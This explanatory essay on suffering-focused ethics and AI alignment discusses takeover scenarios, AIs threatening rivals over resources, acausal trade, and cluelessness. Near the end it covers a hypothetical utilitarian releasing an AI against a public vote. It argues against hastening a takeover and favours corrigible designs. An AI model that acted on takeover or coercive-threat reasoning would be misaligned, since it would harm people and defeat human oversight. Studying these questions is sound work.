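AIs with different goals might fight over resources even if none of them wanted anyone to suffer. DiGiovanni explains that an AI might do harm as a tactic when negotiations fail, even though every side would have been better off with a compromise. Human wars can start the same way, when each side exaggerates its strength or doubts that the other will keep its promises.

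Compassion could make an AI easier to threaten. Gloor describes an AI with human values whose rivals threaten to do things terrible by human standards unless it gives up its resources. A rival could threaten a paperclip AI only by threatening its paperclips, and nobody would suffer if the rival carried out that threat. If the compassionate AI gave in, it would give its rival control of the future and might encourage further threats, but if it refused, the rival might do what it had threatened.

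On the other hand, DiGiovanni thinks a misaligned AI might be especially willing to start conflicts. In a world with five powerful AIs, aligning one could remove an aggressor but also create a new target for threats. Aligning all five with humane values would remove most reasons to make such threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. For example, two AIs about to go to war could agree to run a simulation of the war that contains no sentient beings and accept the result. The winner would be the same, but nobody would suffer. This works only if both sides trust the simulation and the loser keeps its word. The organisation has also investigated whether training AIs in games where one player's gain is always another's loss makes them spiteful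 in other settings.

### Could an aligned AI prevent suffering elsewhere?

Gloor concludes that alignment work is probably good from the perspective of people who prioritize preventing suffering, despite the risk of near misses. An AI that cared about suffering, unlike an indifferent one, would give up some efficiency to avoid it, for example by running fewer and less detailed simulations.

A compassionate AI could also prevent suffering that would continue after human extinction. DiGiovanni notes that the Milky Way may contain billions of planets that could support life. We have found no sign of alien civilisations, but these planets could still have animals, which would not send signals and might suffer as wild animals do here. If humans died out and left no AI behind, nobody from Earth could help them.

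Suppose inhabited planets within reach contain 10,000 units of suffering. A compassionate AI prevents half of it and causes 1,000 units of its own, leaving 4,000 fewer than if humans had gone extinct. But trying to build such an AI might produce a near miss that adds 100,000 units. On these invented numbers, extinction would lead to less expected suffering if the chance of a near miss exceeded about 4%.

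Gloor thinks suffering we fail to prevent is a smaller concern than suffering we might cause, because the observable universe looks empty and humanity could help only if it put compassionate values firmly in control of the future. DiGiovanni adds that helping distant animals requires settling space, which would also give our descendants the means to cause suffering there.

Alignment's advantage over a takeover is less clear than its advantage over extinction, because an indifferent AI that took inhabited planets apart for raw material would also end the suffering on them. Alignment would have the advantage if the indifferent AI left those planets alone, or if what it built from them contained more suffering than it had ended.

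The most speculative part of the case is that an AI might influence places nothing from Earth can ever reach. It would do this through acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can never communicate with or causally affect each other. Suppose an AI here wants less suffering, and one in an unreachable galaxy wants more art. Each works out that the other probably exists and reasons in much the same way. The AI here then creates some art, expecting that its counterpart will, by the same reasoning, prevent some suffering. This resembles a game against an exact copy of yourself, where you can infer from your own decision to cooperate that your copy will cooperate too.

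For this to work, the universe must contain such agents, and they and our AI must be able to predict each other's reasoning without contact. It must also be rational to treat one's own choice as a guide to what a distant agent will do, which decision theorists dispute. The distant agents must be able to prevent suffering without giving up too much else. Finally, our AI must care enough about suffering to seek this in return, and alignment with ordinary human values does not guarantee that it would.

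Even if all of these assumptions are true, acausal trade could go badly, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on guidance for preventing high-stakes mistakes in such trade. The benefits also might not require an aligned AI on Earth. Gloor mentions that an unaligned AI might trade with an aligned one and do good things after all. If such bargains are possible at a distance, compassionate civilisations elsewhere might persuade even a misaligned AI here to use robots that feel no pain.

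## What should someone with these values do while the answer is uncertain?

Hardly any of the writers who raise these doubts say that people should welcome an AI takeover, let alone hasten one. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *About us* page that its main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, which it pursues "within a framework of commonsensical value pluralism and with a strong focus on cooperation". In an essay published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Ajantaival (2022) defends the view that only bad experiences count, but still argues that nobody should try to create an empty world. The essay recommends "pragmatically absolute non-violence, non-aggression, and respect toward other sentient beings".

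These writers give several reasons, some stronger than others. Some of the reasons count only against causing a takeover, so a person could accept them and still be glad if one happened.

### Reasons not to hasten a takeover

The simplest reason not to kill people is that it violates their rights. This reason holds whatever the long-run balance of suffering, but a strict negative utilitarian cannot rely on it. The *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ* suggests a substitute, based on some negative utilitarians' view that what matters is avoiding frustrated desires. Killing people frustrates nearly all their desires, but ordinary life also frustrates some. Suppose killing everyone frustrated 100 desires per person, and each later generation of the same size would have had 20 unmet desires per person. Over more than five generations, extinction would then leave fewer frustrated desires. The substitute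 therefore counts against killing people only over a short period.

Another reason is that nobody knows whether a takeover would reduce suffering. Ajantaival points out that we don't know how common life is in the part of the universe we could reach, or whether our civilisation would cause more suffering there than another would. Suppose humanity became able and willing to end all life on Earth painlessly to prevent suffering. A civilisation that capable and compassionate could probably do more good by surviving to prevent suffering elsewhere.

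Uncertainty about whether an AI takeover would be worse than a human-controlled future is a good reason not to welcome one, but by itself it gives no more reason to prevent a takeover than to cause one. The case for caution also depends on a takeover being hard to reverse, because people who acted on a guess would then lose the chance to correct it.

Other moral views might also be right. Suppose someone is 60% confident in strong negative utilitarianism, on which a takeover would be better by 100 units, and 40% confident in a view on which it would be worse by 1,000. Weighting each by its probability gives 60 − 400 = −340, so this person should oppose the takeover. But if the takeover were better by 1,000 units on the first view, the result would be +200. The answer depends on how we compare units between moral theories, and there is no agreed way to do that. Lukas Gloor mentions the alternative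 of an imagined parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. After bargaining, the delegates would probably agree to prevent the worst futures, which they all dislike, and not to interfere with human survival.

Real people can bargain in the same way. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, gives the example of two factions that could each achieve 80% of their aims by compromising but far less by fighting. Ajantaival adds that for someone who wants to minimise suffering, an empty future is only slightly better than a decent one, while a decent future is enormously better than a terrible one. If, to use invented numbers, the empty future contained no suffering, the decent one 10 units and the terrible one 10,000, replacing the decent future with the empty one would prevent 10 units. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the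 terrible future to the decent one would prevent about 100 on average, and nearly everyone would be willing to help with that.

This is probably the most persuasive reason for people who care only about consequences, but it depends on their having little power, because someone who could decide the future alone would have less need of allies.

Violence would also discredit concern for suffering. Ajantaival imagines a small group trying to shut down factory farms by force. The attempt would probably fail, and it would turn more powerful groups against the cause. Vinding worries that people hostile to altruists could even take revenge on them by hurting others, since altruists care about others' suffering. Nobody planning a takeover could count on success, and people would remember a failed attempt, even if a successful one might leave no public to be outraged.

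### What cluelessness means

Apart from the appeal to rights, most of these reasons depend on predictions, including the prediction that cooperation will lead to less suffering. Some philosophers think we cannot make such predictions well enough to guide our choices. They call this problem cluelessness, or having no good reason to think an act's total long-run effects are good rather than bad.

Being clueless is different from thinking the odds are even. Suppose that preventing a takeover would either benefit animals by 100 units or harm them by 100. If the chance of a benefit is exactly 50%, the expected effect is zero, and one extra unit of benefit would be enough to favor prevention. A clueless person cannot justify 50% or any other single figure. If every figure from 37% to 65% seems equally defensible, the expected effect lies anywhere from −26 to +30. Adding one unit moves the range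 to −25 to +31, so the expected effect could still be either a harm or a benefit.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on cluelessness, argues that besides not knowing the odds, we have not even thought of many of the possibilities and can describe the others only roughly. He also argues that merely feeling that one option is better is not a reason to choose it. Buhler made much the same complaint about Adelstein's 65% estimate.

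Buhler's agnosticism about whether preventing a takeover is good for animals is an example of cluelessness. It doesn't support people who want a takeover, since they know no more about the long-run effects than anyone else.

Cluelessness also weakens the argument for cooperation. People have plenty of experience of compromise working better than fighting, but only over years and centuries, and the argument is about suffering over millions of years. Someone who fully accepts cluelessness can still keep promises and refuse to kill, but needs reasons that do not depend on the far future.

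### Three ways around cluelessness

Buhler considers three ways in which someone could support AI safety work without knowing what it does for animals, and objects to each.

One response to this uncertainty is to give some species priority. A person might think that humans matter far more than other animals, or that humans will vastly outnumber them in the long run. Buhler replies that both claims are very uncertain. Even if they were true, the person would have to show that AI safety helps humans more than it might harm animals, and that it is a better choice than helping humans in ways that probably don't harm animals. Buhler's example is treating cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known.

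Another option is to set aside the effects we cannot judge, which Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) call bracketing in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In one version, we look for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom we can judge the effects, and do what is best for them. The idea is attractive in ordinary cases. A mosquito net will probably save a child from malaria, and it seems odd that our ignorance about the year 1,000,000 should cancel that reason to provide one.

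Buhler objects that the verdict can depend on how we group the beneficiaries. In the invented case in the next table, preventing a takeover benefits humans by 50 units and harms farmed animals by 10 to 100, depending on how much their suffering counts. The effect on wild animals could range from −1,000 to +1,000.

| Who is set aside | Who is left | Effect of preventing a takeover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
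| Nobody | Everyone | −1,050 to +1,040 | None |
| Wild animals | Humans and farmed animals | −50 to +40 | None |
| All animals | Humans | +50 | Prevent it |
| Humans and wild animals | Farmed animals | −100 to −10 | Do not prevent it |

Most people would set aside all animals and conclude that AI safety is good. But we are just as clueless about humans and wild animals taken together, so we could set them aside instead and conclude that AI safety is bad. A defender of bracketing might say that we should set aside as few beings as possible, which here means only the wild animals. That gives no verdict in this example either, because we don't know how to weigh the farmed animals against the humans. If we did know, and the harm to farmed animals were exactly 10, the total for the two groups would be +40 and the problem would disappear. Bracketing therefore works better for someone with firm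 views about how much a chicken matters. A strong negative utilitarian would also question the +50, since part of it is happiness that people would otherwise miss.

Kollin and colleagues discuss a more general objection, that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. They describe a way to avoid this when applying bracketing to a series of choices. They also conclude that bracketing favours helping beings in the near future over trying to shape the distant future. A person who followed bracketing might therefore work on hen cages or malaria rather than AI takeover.

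In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni proposes a related rule that sets aside moral views instead of beneficiaries. Suppose someone is 70% confident in a theory that counts only consequences, and that theory doesn't determine whether helping an AI to take over would be better or worse than refusing. Their other 30% goes to rights-based views that forbid helping to kill people. Under this rule, they set aside the first theory because it gives no answer and follow the rights-based views, so they should refuse even though they think those views are probably wrong. The rule doesn't help someone who is certain that only consequences matter.

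The remaining way is to pair AI safety with enough work for animals to make up for any harm AI safety does to them. Buhler objects that nobody knows how much animal work would be enough. Suppose a programme of AI safety work harms animals by somewhere between 10 and 1,000 units, and each million dollars spent on animals spares them 10. Making up for the harm would then cost anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. The animal work must also not harm humans by more than AI safety helps them. Buhler compares this with the idea that AI progress is good for humanity if people also invest in safety, which may be true but leaves open how much they need to invest.

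Still, the pairing can be an improvement even if a person doesn't get the amount exactly right. Even $1 million spent well on animals would leave them better off than spending nothing, though it would not guarantee that the pairing benefits them overall.

In *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, Xia (2025) shows how the right division of effort depends on which futures are likely. As an illustration, Xia supposes a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% chance of a future that is excellent for everyone. The remaining 90% might be acceptable for humans but bad for animals. People doing ordinary AI safety work have little reason to address those futures. At these probabilities, a catastrophe would have to be more than 18 times as bad for animals as those futures to matter more in expectation. Xia notes, however, that the 90% might include many futures in which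 AI changes very little.

### Making the worst outcomes less likely

Gloor advises people with "downside-focused" values to make the worst futures less likely, whoever ends up in control. These are people whose values, in practice, recommend preventing bad things over creating good ones. By his rough estimate, they include anyone who thinks preventing extreme suffering is at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the greatest possible happiness.

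One of his examples shows why such people should work on making the spread of suffering less likely rather than on building a paradise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth goes on as it is now and a 10% chance that suffering spreads through space. If the first future contains 1 unit of suffering and the second contains a million, turning the first into a perfect paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation. Lowering the chance of the second from 10% to 9% would prevent about 10,000 units.

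For AI, this means choosing designs that fail less badly. Suppose success leads to 10 units of suffering, an ordinary failure to 100, and the worst failure to 10,000. An ambitious design succeeds 90% of the time and has a 1% chance of the worst failure. A cautious design succeeds 80% of the time but has a 0.1% chance of the worst failure. Expected suffering is 118 units with the ambitious design and about 38 with the cautious one.

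Gloor suggests several ways to get this kind of safety:

- making AI corrigible, so that people have longer to notice and repair a mistake;
- building a limited AI first, whose job is to keep the world stable and prevent an arms race;
- not trying to give early systems a complete description of human values, since a flawed attempt could produce a near miss.

He also recommends work on AI policy, because developers racing one another have less time to be careful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* page likewise suggests people who want to reduce suffering should help ease the race. Gloor expects alignment research to be about neutral or slightly good for downside-focused people if researchers give little attention to the worst failures, and very good if they give them a lot.

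The main attraction of this advice is that people can follow it without deciding whether humans or AI would cause more suffering. It can conflict with cooperation, however. The cautious design in the example fails about twice as often, and its ordinary failures might kill everyone, so people who want humanity to survive would reasonably object. Gloor thinks most of the measures he lists would appeal to both sides, because a design with several layers of protection is sensible whatever one's values. But he wrote this in 2018, and warned that the two sides' priorities might diverge if researchers came to believe they had little time left.

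The advice also doesn't completely avoid the problem of cluelessness, because a measure that seems to prevent the worst futures could have effects that nobody has thought of. But the advice's defenders can at least explain how a particular safeguard would prevent a particular failure, while nobody can explain how human survival would affect insects overall.

### Does survival keep options open?

Some people think that uncertainty is a reason to keep humanity in control. They argue that our descendants will know more than we do and can decide not to settle space if they conclude that it would cause too much suffering, whereas extinction is irreversible. On this argument, even someone who thinks that suffering-focused ethics is probably right should protect human survival now and leave the decision for later.

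Gloor replies that the option to stop protects us mainly in the futures where we need it least. Descendants who reflected carefully and cared about suffering would probably avoid most of it anyway. The danger comes from futures in which such people are not in charge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that future decision-makers are careful and compassionate and the future contains 10 units of suffering, and an 80% chance that they are not and it contains 1,000. Expected suffering is then 802 units. Only the compassionate group would use the option to stop, so it would reduce expected suffering by at most 2 units.

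Gloor thinks the option has some value. Careful descendants might discover that they could prevent a great deal of suffering elsewhere, which would make their survival valuable for a reason we cannot yet see. The argument is also stronger for people who give substantial weight to views on which a happy future matters a lot. He rejects only the claim that a small chance that such views are right, perhaps a few per cent, is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

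A takeover complicates the argument because people could survive and still lose the ability to choose their future. A misaligned AI with fixed goals would take that choice away even if it kept people alive. A government that locked in today's values would also take it away from later generations. Someone who wants to keep options open therefore has reason to oppose both, and to care about who will make the decisions as well as whether anyone survives to make them.

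### Do utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity?

In *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks accuses people with impartial moral views of being a danger to everyone else. He argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, the theory would favour giving the resources to AIs, even if no humans were left. Hendrycks cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He takes this as a sign that utilitarians would side with the AIs if they had to choose.

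There is little evidence that people at AI companies would act on this. The essay lists personal and professional ties between company leaders and the effective altruism movement, but concedes that perhaps none of those people would endorse human extinction. It also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. That is one person's estimate, but even a much smaller share could matter if it included people with access to powerful systems.

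The AI Frontiers essay criticises the wish to fill the universe with happy AIs, which strong negative utilitarians do not share. Part of the criticism still applies to them, and to some animal ethicists, because they too refuse to favour humans just for being human. The essay describes a hypothetical public vote to keep humans in control of AI, and a utilitarian who releases an AI anyway because the stakes seem so high. An animal advocate might be tempted to do the same after a vote to keep factory farms. The advocate would be overriding millions of people based on a prediction about animals that, if Buhler is right, nobody is in a position to make.

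Several people answered the essay in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of a post called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that a misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, not anyone's well-being, so a utilitarian who wants happy AIs has as much reason as anybody to solve alignment first. Another said that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing or might mostly suffer. These are good replies to the charge that utilitarians should welcome any AI takeover, but they are weaker against Hendrycks's example, in which someone deliberately releases an AI that does share utilitarian values.

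The essay proposes replacing impartiality with "Eigenism", the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. A commenter objected that, according to a table in the paper on Eigenism, a family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The theory would give us a reason to oppose people who want to replace humanity with machines, but it would presumably give very little weight to a chicken on a farm that nobody visits, and even less to a fish in the sea.
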